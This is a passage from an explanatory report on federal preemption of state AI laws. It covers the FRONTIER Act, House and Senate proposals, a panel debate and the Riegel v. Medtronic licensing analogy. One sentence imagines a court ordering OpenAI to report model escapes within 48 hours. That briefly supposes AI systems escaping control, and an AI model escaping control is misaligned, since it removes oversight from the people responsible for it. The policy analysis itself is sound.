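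By late November none of these efforts had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress has two main proposals. The first, a bipartisan House draft from June, would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. The second, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar new state duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but keep generally applicable laws and protections for minors. On November 19 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Her party takes control of the House in January.

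At a panel on December 1, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, answered that conflicting rules are a real burden, citing states that require age checks while restricting the data needed to perform them, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The New Mexico judge faced a similar conflict between age checks and federal privacy law, so a single national rule would help only if it resolved that conflict.

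The FRONTIER Act would probably allow the lawsuits but limit what judges could order. Nuisance and consumer protection laws apply to every business, so the nonprofits and the states could sue. If a judge then ordered OpenAI to hire an outside auditor and report escapes within 48 hours, the company could argue that these were new state duties in two of the barred areas. The state would answer that the duties came from a general law and a proven violation. An order about how chatbots treat teenagers would be less open to this challenge, because the bill protects state rules for minors.

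A federal license could displace more, including injury suits under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient injured by a burst heart catheter couldn't sue under state law over its design, because the device had been through PMA, the FDA's most demanding review, and the medical device statute preempts additional state requirements. In 1996 the Court had allowed such suits over a device cleared through the easier 510(k) route. If Congress wrote a similar clause into an AI law, the family in the Finch example could lose their case once a regulator approved the chatbot. Such a clause would give large developers a reason to accept licensing and Congress a reason to demand a thorough review in exchange. Shavell's conclusion that liability and regulation usually work best together is an argument for leaving the clause out.

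According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were discussing a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A company could challenge a block in federal court, but no text had appeared, and negotiators were still deciding how much power the government would have. The wording would matter if judges came to treat a model's release as speech, because *Freedman* requires the government to go to court and prove its case, while under the reported terms the company would have to sue.
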